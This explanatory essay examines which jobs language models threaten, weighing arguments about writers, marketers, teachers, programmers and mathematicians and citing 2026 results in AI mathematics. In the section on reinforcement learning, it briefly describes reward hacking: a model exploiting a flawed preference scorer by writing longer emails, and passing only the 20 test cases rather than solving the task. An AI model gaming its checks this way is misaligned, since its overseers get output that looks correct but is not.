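# Which jobs large language models threaten: writing, marketing, teaching, programming and mathematics

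## Symbolic work, tasks and what "exposure" means

Large language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and code and produce text, code or mathematics on request. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, made them familiar to the public. Economists, AI companies and the workers concerned have argued ever since about whose jobs the models put at risk. Much of the argument is about symbolic work, whose product is a string of symbols, such as a manual, an advertisement, a lesson plan, a computer program or a proof. Technical writers, marketers, teachers, programmers and mathematicians all do a lot of symbolic work, but some do more than others. A mathematician's finished product is almost entirely symbols, while a primary school teacher also has to manage a classroom.

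### How a language model works

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. In training, the model processes a stretch of existing text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After enough repetitions, the model can continue sequences that were not in its training data. To answer a request, it picks a likely token, adds it to the sequence, and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers usually train the model further on human ratings of its answers, which makes its answers better match what users want.

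This procedure does not require the symbols to be English. In *GPTs are GPTs*, an early study of which American jobs the technology might affect, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) point out that the same kind of model can process computer code, protein sequences and chess moves. A model learns to write proofs and press releases by the same procedure, although the two look very different to a reader and proofs are much easier to check.

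### Computers that needed written rules

Earlier software needed a programmer to write out every step. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) built an influential account of computers and work on this fact in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. They call a task "routine" if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Driving through city traffic is routine to most adults, but it was not routine in this sense in 2003, because nobody could write down the rules for it. They took the point from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Economists use "tacit" for this kind of knowledge, which comes from practice, and "codified" for knowledge that people can write down and teach from text.

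Autor and colleagues expected computers to replace people in routine tasks, such as record-keeping and calculation, and to make people more productive in others, such as legal writing, persuading, selling, and forming and testing hypotheses. American data from 1960 to 1998 fitted this prediction. From the 1970s, labour spent on routine tasks fell and labour spent on analysis and dealing with people rose, with the largest shifts in the industries that computerised fastest.

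Drafting a manual or a lesson seemed safe by this reasoning, because nobody can state the rules for a clear explanation. But not everyone thought technical writing was safe. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, worked with machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not, then used a statistical model to estimate the probability of automation for 702. The probability was 0.038 for writers and authors, 0.055 for editors, 0.0044 for elementary school teachers, 0.014 for marketing managers, 0.047 for mathematicians, 0.48 for computer programmers and 0.89 for technical writers. Technical writing was also among the occupations the researchers had hand-labelled as automatable, a label they used only when they thought machines could do every task in a job. Technical writers' work includes interviewing engineers, so the label is odd.

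Language models do not need people to write out the rules for a task. Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, treated tacit knowledge, the rules people apply without being able to state them, as the main limit on what computers had been able to take over. Autor also described how computer scientists were trying to overcome this limit by building machines that infer such rules from human examples. A language model is one of these machines. No one gave it the rules for a good installation guide, but its training text contains many such guides. It cannot learn in this way what nobody wrote down, such as why the engineers dropped a feature last month.

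### Tasks and occupations

A task is one activity, such as drafting a manual. An occupation is the set of tasks that an employer pays one kind of worker to do. Most research on AI and jobs takes its lists of both from O*NET, the US government's database of the tasks and skills in each occupation. The version that Eloundou and colleagues used had 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks.

O*NET OnLine's *Technical Writers* lists fifteen tasks for that occupation. In some of them, the writer gathers information by interviewing production and engineering staff, studying drawings and product samples, and watching people make or operate the equipment. The writer then organises and drafts the material, edits colleagues' writing, and chooses illustrations. After publication, the writer follows developments in the field to see which documents need revising and maintains the online help pages. The list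 also includes arranging for material to be typed and duplicated, a sign that such descriptions change slowly.

Eloundou and colleagues concede that splitting a job into tasks like this may leave out skills that a competent worker needs but nobody lists, and that some tasks depend on others (a writer who has misunderstood the engineer will draft the wrong instructions, however fluently). Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found another problem when they compared a national survey of American workers with the records of AI companies. Researchers had classified more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations as the task of editing written materials, yet only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which the database lists that task. Most people edit as part of a larger task, such as preparing a report or a legal document, so the record of a conversation may not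 show which occupation the editing belonged to.

### Exposure, automation and augmentation

Exposure is the extent to which a language model can do, or greatly speed up, an occupation's tasks. Eloundou and colleagues count a task as exposed if a model, or software built on one, would at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality. This is a measure of theoretical exposure, which is based on judgements of what models could do, while observed exposure is based on records of what people use them for. Neither is a forecast of job loss, and Eloundou and colleagues state that their measure does not distinguish uses that help workers from uses that displace them.

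Use of a model is called automation when the model does a task in the worker's place, and augmentation when it helps a worker who still does the task. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) applied this distinction to conversations with Claude, the AI company Anthropic's model, and computed the split for each task in the occupational database. Anthropic's later reports classify a request to translate a document as automation, along with a request to edit an email followed by a request to make it more casual. They classify conversations as augmentation when the user learns something, works through a task in several rounds or gets feedback. In the January 2026 report, these made up just over half of the conversations on Anthropic's chat service.

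The same product can be made either way. Anthropic (2026) found that the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that produced one in Claude Code, a tool in which users delegate more, contained a single human prompt. So the label describes how someone used the model, and the same task can fall under either heading. The label is also weaker evidence about jobs than it seems. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) reports that 62% of the Claude conversations matching the task of preparing, administering and grading tests were automated use. That figure leaves out teachers who grade by hand, and teachers who have a model do the grading still have to teach their classes.

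A high exposure score is weak evidence of what will happen to a job. In an invented example, a technical writer works 40 hours a week, spending 10 on interviewing engineers and organising the documentation site, and 30 on drafting, editing and updating pages. A model halves the time needed for the second group of tasks. Measured by time, the job is 75% exposed, and a week's output now takes 25 hours instead of 40.

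Suppose a company employs eight such writers. If it wants no more documentation than before, five of them can produce all of it, and the other three lose their jobs. If it keeps all eight and has them spend the spare hours testing instructions on the real product, nobody loses a job, but the work changes. If it has a backlog of undocumented products, the eight can produce 60% more documentation than before. The exposure score is 75% in all three cases, but the outcome depends on how much documentation the company wants and how it uses the time saved.

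Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles. In the example above, the three lost jobs might well be vacancies that the company never advertises, which would hardly affect the eight writers but would make it harder for a graduate to find a first job. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report more code per person, more sales per representative and a smaller share of junior positions in the company's technical hiring. They also found that reading everything their AI agents produced would take even non-technical employees half the working week, so some of the time saved on producing work goes into deciding what to check. Ordinary employers may have quite different experiences,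 since Anthropic sells Claude and the 58 companies had all chosen to buy it.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Arguments about AI and jobs often fail to distinguish between which tasks a model can do, which skills gain or lose value, and which occupations shrink.

The models of late 2026 are very capable at tasks and can work for hours without a person stepping in. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark consists of 1,320 pieces of real work, such as documents, spreadsheets and presentations, from 44 occupations. According to the research group Epoch AI, an expert in the field compares the model's version with a human professional's without knowing which is which. The AI data company Mercor lists Claude Opus 5 at 85.6% on the original tasks, with several rivals within about a point. The same model scores 62.9% on Mercor's own extension of the benchmark. The new tasks may be harder, or developers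 may have tuned their models to the public ones.

Models do much worse on longer assignments. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* benchmark gives them 50 professional tax assignments in which they must search a client's records and notice problems the client may have missed. The best model passes 10.8% of attempts, where a pass means meeting 95% of the marking criteria. That standard is severe, though perhaps reasonable for a tax return. For technical writers, the comparison suggests that a model can already draft a good page from good notes but is less dependable when it has to discover what the notes left out.

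The value of skills is a separate matter, because it depends on what the model leaves for people to do. Bick and colleagues summarise earlier research this way: tasks that a new technology performs tend to lose value, and tasks that complement it tend to gain. The model in Autor and colleagues shows why. In simplified notation, they write output as

Q = (R + C)¹⁻ᵝ × Nᵝ

where R is routine labour, C is computing power, N is nonroutine labour and β is a number between 0 and 1. Computing can stand in for routine labour one for one, since the two are simply added together. When computing gets cheaper, companies buy more of it, and the pay for routine work falls with its price. But the value of one more unit of nonroutine labour is β × ((R + C)/N)¹⁻ᵝ, which rises as C rises. Put language models in the place of C and drafting in the place of R, and fluent prose gets cheaper while the ability to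 get a straight answer out of an engineer gets dearer. The result holds only as long as the technology cannot also do the work in N.

It is also easy to misjudge which skills N includes. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers at Anthropic increasingly stress autonomy and judgement over technical expertise and the ability to implement things, which would be surprising if technical skill always gained importance.

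Whether an occupation shrinks is a separate question. Autor and colleagues estimated that almost half of the effect they measured came from changes in tasks within occupations that kept the same name, so the demand for skills can change a lot before any job title disappears. Few occupations use AI for most of their tasks. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) puts the share of occupations with AI use in at least three quarters of their tasks at 0.4%, against an earlier estimate of 4% by Handa and colleagues. The tenfold gap means that neither figure is precise, but both are small. Jobs can still be lost when AI does only some of the tasks. The company with eight writers could let three of them go even if people still did all the interviewing. New work can offset such losses, and Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a model of the US economy in 2030,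 includes tasks that AI creates as well as those it automates, augments or leaves alone.

The three main positions in the debate start from different questions. Some people focus mostly on skills and expect programming and mathematical ability to gain value, while technical writing, marketing and teaching are at risk. Others take the opposite view, based on what models can do, and expect them to automate programming and mathematics first and other desk work afterwards. A third group focuses on occupations and argues that exposure does not by itself endanger a job, no matter which occupation is most exposed.

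## The case that writing jobs lose while programming and mathematics gain

People who expect programmers and mathematicians to gain from language models while writers, marketers and teachers lose usually reason like this:

- Models make strings of symbols almost free.
- Anyone whose product is the text itself now has to compete with them.
- Anyone who can formalise a problem, direct a model, check its output and build systems around it can produce more than before.
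- Programming and mathematical skill therefore gain value, and technical writing, marketing and teaching are at risk.

Formalising a problem means stating it so exactly that a machine can work on it, as a programmer does in a specification. The argument applies Autor, Levy and Murnane's reasoning about routine work to drafting, with the further claim that people with technical training are the ones who can supply whatever a draft still needs.

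### Where the argument came from

People began to worry about writing jobs as soon as the models could write passably. In the summer of 2020, OpenAI gave a few hundred developers access to GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The columnist Farhad Manjoo, in Gulf News' *Artificial intelligence*, thought a machine might soon replace columnists. That September, Davies (2020) predicted that GPT-3 would affect corporate copywriters before novelists and poets, because companies want the smooth, shallow prose it produced.

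Programmers were almost as worried. One developer had already used GPT-3 to build a tool that turned a plain English description into a working website. The programmer Adam (2020) wrote in *Fun with GPT-3* that he might soon be out of a job if such tools worked too well.

OpenAI's researchers made an early, cautious case for the technical side in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on Codex, a model that writes programs. They expected Codex to lower the cost of software somewhat, but noted that making software also involves conferring with colleagues, writing design specifications and upgrading old systems. American statistics count "computer programmers" separately from "software developers", who do more of this work, earn more and had better prospects. The researchers thought Codex might create new work for engineers who were good at using it but might also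 displace some programmers, and they called their analysis highly preliminary.

The debate uses the terms "wordcel" and "shape rotator". According to Know Your Meme's *Wordcel / Shape Rotator / Mathcel*, a Twitter user called roon popularised "wordcel" in late 2021 as an insult for people who are good with words and feel under-rewarded. A "shape rotator" is the opposite type, someone who is good at mathematics and engineering. The name comes from tests in which people rotate solid objects in their heads. The terms spread widely in February 2022, after the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used them.

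This talk was mostly about status. In an essay that month, roon pointed to engineers who had become the richest people in the world and to journalists whose incomes were falling. The academic Kevin Munger, in *Sympathy for the Wordcel*, counted himself among the losers and blamed Twitter, Instagram and television. The two types also did not match occupations. VICE's *OK, WTF Are Wordcels and Shape Rotators?* quotes roon as saying that science and engineering have wordcels too.

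Roon supplied the insult but made a much milder forecast about jobs and language models in late 2022. *Generative AI*, a joint post by roon and the economics blogger Noah Smith, described a "sandwich" workflow in which a person writes a prompt, the model generates options, and the person picks one and edits it. They expected marketers, lawyers and columnists to work this way, and most of them to be better off. They also expected Copilot, a coding assistant, to create more programmers.

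In a column excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *What are the actual dangers of advanced AI?* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that AI might severely limit the status and earnings of the "wordcel" class. He argued that writing well would become a less valuable skill within five years because AI can improve almost any text. But he expected AI to displace jobs dealing with "words and symbols", which include a good deal of programming, and he imagined a skilled carpenter overtaking the articulate lawyer.

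Cowen comes closer to the full argument in a later pamphlet, which Kling quotes in *Tyler Cowen on the state of economics and AI*. Cowen writes that graduates in mathematics, computer science and physics are outcompeting economists in finance, because quantitative skill is essential there and anyone who has it can pick up the economics quickly. But finance is only one industry, and an unusually quantitative one. Elsewhere he has put more weight on initiative. He told the online magazine Every that the long-run gains would go to talented people with many ideas, who would use AI to carry out their projects, and he listed both translators and mathematicians among the helpers AI would give them. In *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported that by May 2026 Cowen was naming lawyers, consultants and finance partners as likely losers and predicting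 a fall in status for "the egghead class", which would presumably include mathematicians.

*Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026), from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, supports the claim that programming and mathematics jobs will gain. The agency expects AI to fuel growth in computer and mathematical occupations, with 33.5% more data scientists by 2034, 21.8% more actuaries and 15.8% more software developers, compared with 3.1% growth across all occupations. The occupations it expects to shrink are mostly clerical, and its table does not cover technical writers, marketers or teachers. However, *How to get good at something useful*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, cautions against training as an actuary, as well as a writer or translator.

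### A reference manual drafted from the code

Suppose a company is about to release a new version of its payments software, which other companies build into their websites. The release needs a reference manual explaining what each of the software's 200 functions does, what inputs it takes and what errors it can produce. A technical writer used to spend two weeks reading the code, questioning the developers and writing the manual. Now a developer gives the code to a model, asks for a manual in the company's usual format, and spends a day reading and correcting it.

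This works because the code already contains most of what such an entry needs. If the refund function rejects any amount larger than the original payment, the model can state that rule. But the code doesn't show that banks take five days to return the money, or that the company plans to withdraw the function next year. The model may also record a mistake as a rule. If a bug makes the function reject refunds under one dollar, the manual may tell customers that the minimum refund is one dollar. OpenAI's *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* warned that Codex might make it easier to keep code documented, but might also spread subtle errors through the documentation and cause bugs later. A good model in 2026 may well flag the one-dollar limit, but someone who knows what the company intended still has to say whether it is correct.

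The writer still has to get the missing facts from the developers, try the examples on a clean machine, write the guide for customers who are upgrading, and decide which few of the 200 entries a newcomer should read first. The writer also has more to cut, because a model will document functions that no customer should use. "Text, like code, is a liability, not an asset," wrote the software developer thesephist (2022), and unnecessary pages in a manual are a good example.

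So the developer now does in one day what took the writer two weeks. The writer could have given the same code to the same model, but the developer gets the task mainly because the developer can see at a glance whether an entry is right, and the company saves a handover. The blogger ayjay (2022) raised this problem in reply to Smith, who had imagined typing bullet points, letting a model turn them into paragraphs and then editing the result. ayjay asked why the people who pay Smith would not cut out the middleman. Romero (2022) made the same point with the subtitle "My Enhancement, Your Replacement" in *Generative AI*, another reply to the same post.

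The developer's job is also at risk, because a product manager who can have a model write both the refund function and its manual entry may not need the developer for either.

### Code and proofs are strings of symbols too

Language models make code and proofs easier to produce, just as they do prose, so that ease alone is no reason to expect programmers to fare better than writers. Kling, in *Pity the Harvard Undergrad*, divides jobs into work with things, with people and with symbols, and puts writing, calculating and programming in the last group. The programmer Kent Beck, in *More What, Less How*, says that 90% of his own skills are now worth nothing. An opinion piece in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) describes AI as a potentially huge threat to coders and to basic quantitative skills, and advises students to learn both language and mathematics. The investor Peter Thiel goes further and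 expects AI to be worse for mathematical people than for verbal ones.

The claim about people whose product is the text itself is also true, but it covers too few people to support the argument. Thesephist thought that only a "vanishingly small slice" of knowledge work consists of taking in text and producing text, and gave copywriting as the example. A marketer who decides which customers to pursue does more than that, as does a technical writer who tests a product.

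Teaching fits this argument worst. Felten, Raj and Seamans ranked many college teachers among the workers most exposed to language models, but schools do not pay teachers for the text they produce. The threat to teaching has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from the personalised virtual teachers that Manjoo imagined in 2020, or from the collapse of the essay as homework. By July 2022 the writing teacher TB was already discussing GPT-3 essays that looked like students' work (*The Automatic C*). Cowen argues that in two or three years students will no longer be doing the tasks they now hand to AI. If he is right, much of what teachers teach is out of date, but somebody will still have to teach whatever replaces it.

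The conclusion therefore depends on directing and checking. Directing a model may not take technical training at all. For years programmers told laid-off writers to learn to code, and a later VICE article reversed the advice, since many computer scientists expected people to write software in plain English. Beck has a good reply: a description detailed enough to produce the program someone wants is equivalent to a program, whatever language it is in. But people rarely have to specify everything. A model trained on thousands of refund functions can fill in the usual details, and the user only has to notice when they are wrong. Knowing how refunds work may matter more for that than knowing a programming language.

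The ease of checking seems a stronger argument that programming and mathematics will gain. A programmer can run code against a set of tests, and a computer can verify every step of a proof written in a suitable formal language, but an editor has no check as decisive. Bernoff observed in *Will GPT-3's AI make writers obsolete?* that machine prose rarely contains grammatical errors and tends to go wrong because the machine has not understood its source. An editor who only polishes sentences therefore has little to add. An editor who checks the prose against its source is doing much the same job as a programmer looking for a bug, but more slowly and without a test to show when to stop.

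Other people who work with words have better tests than editors. A technical writer can follow their own instructions and see whether they work. A marketer can run two versions of an advertisement and compare the sales. Teachers get exam results, though often months too late to change the lesson.

Easy checking can hurt programmers as well as help them. If tests catch the errors, the model can run the tests itself and try again until the code passes, without anyone reading it. People then have to judge whether the tests check for the right thing or, in mathematics, whether the formal statement is the one they meant to prove. The computer scientist Mary Shaw told IBM that universities need to teach students "to read code written by somebody or something else". That is a real skill, but reading code may not require as many people as writing it did.

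I would expect checking to pay best where mistakes are expensive and machines cannot catch them.

The Nation's *AI Comes for the Writers* argues that AI would reach writers early because an error in a low-grade article hardly matters, so a publisher can do without the checker, whereas an error in a self-driving lorry can kill people. This is probably the best support for the view that writing jobs are at greater risk than programming and mathematics, since faulty payments code loses money and a clumsy blog post does not. But by the same reasoning, writing a leaflet on drug doses would be much safer from AI than writing a script that someone runs once and deletes.

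Even if technical skill gains value, technical occupations may shrink. *practicing my handwriting in 1439*, a reply to Cowen's column, draws a comparison with farming, where machines made each farmer far more productive and the number of farmers dwindled. In *Language Matters, and What Matters Has Changed*, Conrad Wolfram expects demand for programming to keep accelerating, but with AI meeting much of it and very few people writing low-level code. 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI* lists coding and applied mathematics, along with routine writing, among skills with an uncertain future.

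### What the argument predicts

If the argument is right, employment and pay should do better in programming and mathematics than in technical writing, marketing and teaching. If all five fields decline or hold up together, the argument is wrong, even if some of its individual forecasts come true. A stable number of teachers over a few years would prove little, though, because Cowen expects education to adjust very slowly.

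| Kind of work | What the argument predicts | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical writing | Developers take over reference manuals, and companies hire fewer writers, mainly to interview, test and organise | Companies keep as many writers as before, or hire more because they document more |
| Marketing | Copywriters lose work and income first, while people who plan campaigns and measure results do better | Copywriters' work and rates hold up, or planners lose as much as copywriters |
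| Teaching | Demand falls for tutoring, explaining and marking, and later for teachers | Schools and families pay for as much teaching as before, even where students use models heavily |
| Programming | People who specify, review and combine software earn more, and developers multiply even if "programmers" do not | Employment or pay falls among developers, including experienced ones |
| Mathematics | Employers pay more for mathematical training, in research and in jobs such as data science | Models state, prove and check results with little help, and demand for mathematicians falls |

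## The case that programming and mathematics are automated first, and other desk work after

People who make the opposite forecast expect programmers and mathematicians to lose work first. They also start from the fact that models produce code and proofs as readily as prose, but they add that a computer can check code and proofs, which makes it easier to train models on them. Some of them think the order hardly matters, because they expect the rest of office work to follow within a few years.

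### Peter Thiel and "the math people"

Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the data company Palantir, made his forecast in a February 2024 interview with Cowen, published by Conversations with Tyler as *Political Theology*. The interview was mostly about religion and politics, but near the end Cowen asked whether the "wordcels" would lose influence because of language models. Thiel expected the opposite, because AI "seems much worse for the math people than the word people".

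Thiel's one piece of evidence about AI itself was a forecast. People had told him that within three to five years, models would solve every problem in the US Math Olympiad, a contest for the country's best school-age mathematicians. Less than three years later, models were proving results that professional mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so the forecast was, if anything, too cautious.

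The rest of Thiel's case was about using mathematics as an entrance test. He believes that societies began to favour mathematical ability during the French Revolution, because people thought verbal ability ran in families while mathematical talent could turn up anywhere. He thinks Silicon Valley has taken this preference much too far, and that medical schools weed out applicants by testing them on physics and calculus that surgeons hardly need. When he was young and good at chess, he wanted to test everyone on chess instead. IBM's Deep Blue undermined that idea in 1997 by beating the world champion, and he expects computers to undermine mathematics as a test in the same way.

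Thiel's argument is about prestige more than jobs. A calculus exam can still identify people who learn hard things quickly, even if a machine would get full marks. The comparison with chess may also be too comforting for programmers, because people still enjoy paying to watch grandmasters when machines play better, but a company pays a programmer to get a program. Thiel didn't forecast pay. When Cowen asked about the wages of gardeners and carpenters, Thiel replied with questions about growth and inequality.

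In February 2026, Angelo reported on a resurfaced clip of the remark in the Fortune article *Forget the STEM safety net* (2026). The headline referred to "technical roles" and "creative thinkers", which are much wider groups than the original "math people" and "word people". Angelo's evidence was mixed. Employers were advertising for storytellers, but also for people to write prompts and label training data. The unemployment figures did not show that graduates in mathematical fields consistently fared worse than those in verbal ones. Computer engineering had the second-highest unemployment rate of any college major, at 7.8%, but anthropology had the highest, and the rate for aerospace engineering was only 2.2%.

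### Why a checkable answer is good for training

The best argument for Thiel's view, though he did not make it, is based on reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to write what works, including solutions that nobody has written down, whereas predicting the next token teaches it to write what people usually write.

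Suppose the task is to write a function that removes duplicate names from a customer list without changing the order, and the developer has 20 tests for it. In one common method, a training step goes like this:

1. The model writes eight attempts. They differ because it picks its tokens partly at random.
2. A program runs each attempt on the tests. Two attempts pass all 20 and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0.
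3. The software subtracts the average reward, 0.25, from each reward. The passing attempts now have a weight of +0.75 and the failing ones a weight of −0.25.
4. The software changes the model's internal numbers slightly, so that the tokens in the passing attempts become more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely, in proportion to the weights.

The scoring takes seconds and needs no person, so a developer can repeat the step on a huge number of problems. The problems have to be of the right difficulty, because if all eight attempts at one pass, or all fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from it.

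Proofs can work the same way. In the programming language Lean, a person or a model writes a proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step. The checker accepts or rejects the proof, and that result is the reward.

A model can write eight versions of an email advertising running shoes, but no program can test which is best. The developer could train the model on people's choices, but collecting them is slow, and people would choose the email they liked rather than the one that sells the most shoes. A second model trained to imitate those choices would be faster and cheaper, but the first model would learn to exploit its mistakes, for instance by writing longer emails if the second model overrates length.

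Sales would be a better measure. But if 2% of recipients buy after one version and 2.4% after another, the company needs to send each version to about 21,000 people to detect the difference reliably. A single training step that compares eight versions would take about 170,000 recipients and several days. A lesson is even harder to score, because it is meant to improve what pupils can do months later.

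Automatic checks do help models improve, but they have limits even for code. Tests cover only what their author thought of, and a model can earn the reward with a function that handles only the 20 test cases. Having a check also evidently doesn't determine how fast a field advances, since mathematics and programming don't progress at the same rate. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compares two leading models of September 2026 on Epoch AI's indices of ability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

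### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is the best test of the mechanism because a proof checker verifies more of the finished product than software tests do. The results of 2026 fit the mechanism very well.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that Epoch AI uses to test models, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no model had solved, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch had revised the problem set in between, so the scores are not exactly comparable, but the revision is unlikely to explain much of so large a rise. However, a mathematician had already chosen each problem, stated it precisely and worked out the answer, so the score is weak evidence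 of whether a model can find a question worth asking.

The next results were on questions without known answers. On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems OpenAI had given the model. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing for an average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of ChatGPT.

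Leech and colleagues convert this, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000. Each result took about eleven attempts, so if the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each result cost between $1,000 and $11,000. That is far less than a mathematician's salary for the months such a problem might take.

The release also shows the value of computer checking, since the three papers OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had all come without Lean code. But Lean code is only as good as the statement it proves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone who writes this in Lean the obvious way gets a false statement, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A person who knows both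 Lean and mathematics spots the error at once.

Other cases are harder to spot. Xena counts 290 results with Lean code in the October release, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper solves an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it did.

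The most famous result came on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which tells mathematicians how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

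Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. It was too long for anyone to referee by reading, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers certified it within a day. Experts had already vetted the Lean statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted every step.

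The proof is correct, but mathematicians do not yet understand it. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI models, that reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but proves none of them outright. A large part of what mathematicians want from a proof is an explanation of the argument, which the checker cannot score.

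The two releases also differed in how much people contributed. According to Torres's summary of a Quanta Magazine comparison, Alpöge provided months of expert guidance, while most of the October results took a single prompt. An expert therefore still mattered for the hardest problem. This may not last, since the Riemann proof came only six months after a language model first settled a fairly well-known open problem.

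### Whether other desk work follows

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known forecast that automation will spread to other desk work. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Amodei sees models before the public does, but his company also sells them, so his warning is also a kind of advertisement.

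The argument about checking does not by itself support this wider forecast. If models became good at mathematics because proofs are easy to score, they should be slower to master work that is hard to score. The forecast holds only if ability carries over to other work or there is a better way to score that work. Williams raises the possibility that ability will not carry over, and that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics while struggling to plan a wedding.

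Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, have the most direct evidence on this. They distinguish two ways AI could take over tasks. In a "crashing wave", models quickly go from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a "rising tide", they improve gradually on almost everything at once.

To find out which is happening, they took more than 6,000 tasks from O*NET that a language model could shorten by at least 10%, and wrote realistic examples of each. They gave the examples to 41 models and collected over 60,000 ratings of the answers from people with experience of the work. The raters scored each answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see it, where 7 or more meant the manager could use it without edits. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, and 27% were better than an average worker's.

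In these results, newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, and in most fields. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If a task takes a person ten times as long, the odds of success fall only slightly, so a model that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks would succeed on about 53% of ten-hour tasks. An earlier study of software and research tasks by the evaluation group METR found a decline four times as steep, which would put the same model at about 34% on ten-hour tasks.

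Programming and mathematics did not come first:

| Job family in Mertens and colleagues | Occupations it includes | Answers usable without edits | Average time a person needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer and mathematical | Programmers, mathematicians | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Business and financial operations | Marketing specialists | 55.6% | 13.7 hours |
| Management | Marketing managers | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
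| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | Technical writers, editors, copywriters | 57.4% | 14.1 hours |
| Educational instruction and library | Teachers | 61.0% | 7.5 hours |

The longer tasks in computing explain perhaps half of its gap with teaching, and the study's design may explain much of the rest. The models had to answer in 700 words or fewer and could not open files or run code, so they lacked the checks that are supposed to give programming its advantage. The teaching figure also covers only work that a model can do in text, such as planning a lesson, and excludes managing the class.

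Mertens and colleagues project that, if the trend continues, models will complete most of these tasks acceptably 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. They consider this a fast scenario because computing power may not keep growing at the same rate. Even if only 5% of answers are wrong, a manager who cannot tell which ones has to check them all. The study also supplied all the information the model needed for each example, and in an office, gathering that information is often the hard part.

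Forecasts can also underestimate the speed of AI progress. Williams reports that superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records of prediction, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Each Millennium problem, including the Riemann hypothesis, carries a million-dollar prize. But a surprise in mathematics is weak evidence about how soon AI will automate nursing administration or sales.

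### From checkable work to lost jobs

Even with the better argument behind it, Thiel's case is weakest in its inference that jobs will disappear if a computer can check the work. Automatic checking also lets one expert supervise more work. Suppose a programmer needs ten hours to write a feature, six hours to review a model's version line by line, or two hours to review it if good tests have already caught the ordinary mistakes. In a 30-hour week, the programmer can finish three features alone, five by reviewing line by line, or fifteen with the tests. The tests make this programmer far more productive, and more valuable to an employer who wants fifteen features.

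Mathematicians already use checking in this way. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes using AI and Lean to verify his own papers and gives instructions for any colleague who subscribes to a leading model. Rubinstein had Claude Code run his check of the Riemann proof. A few years ago, either task would have required a Lean specialist and a lot of time.

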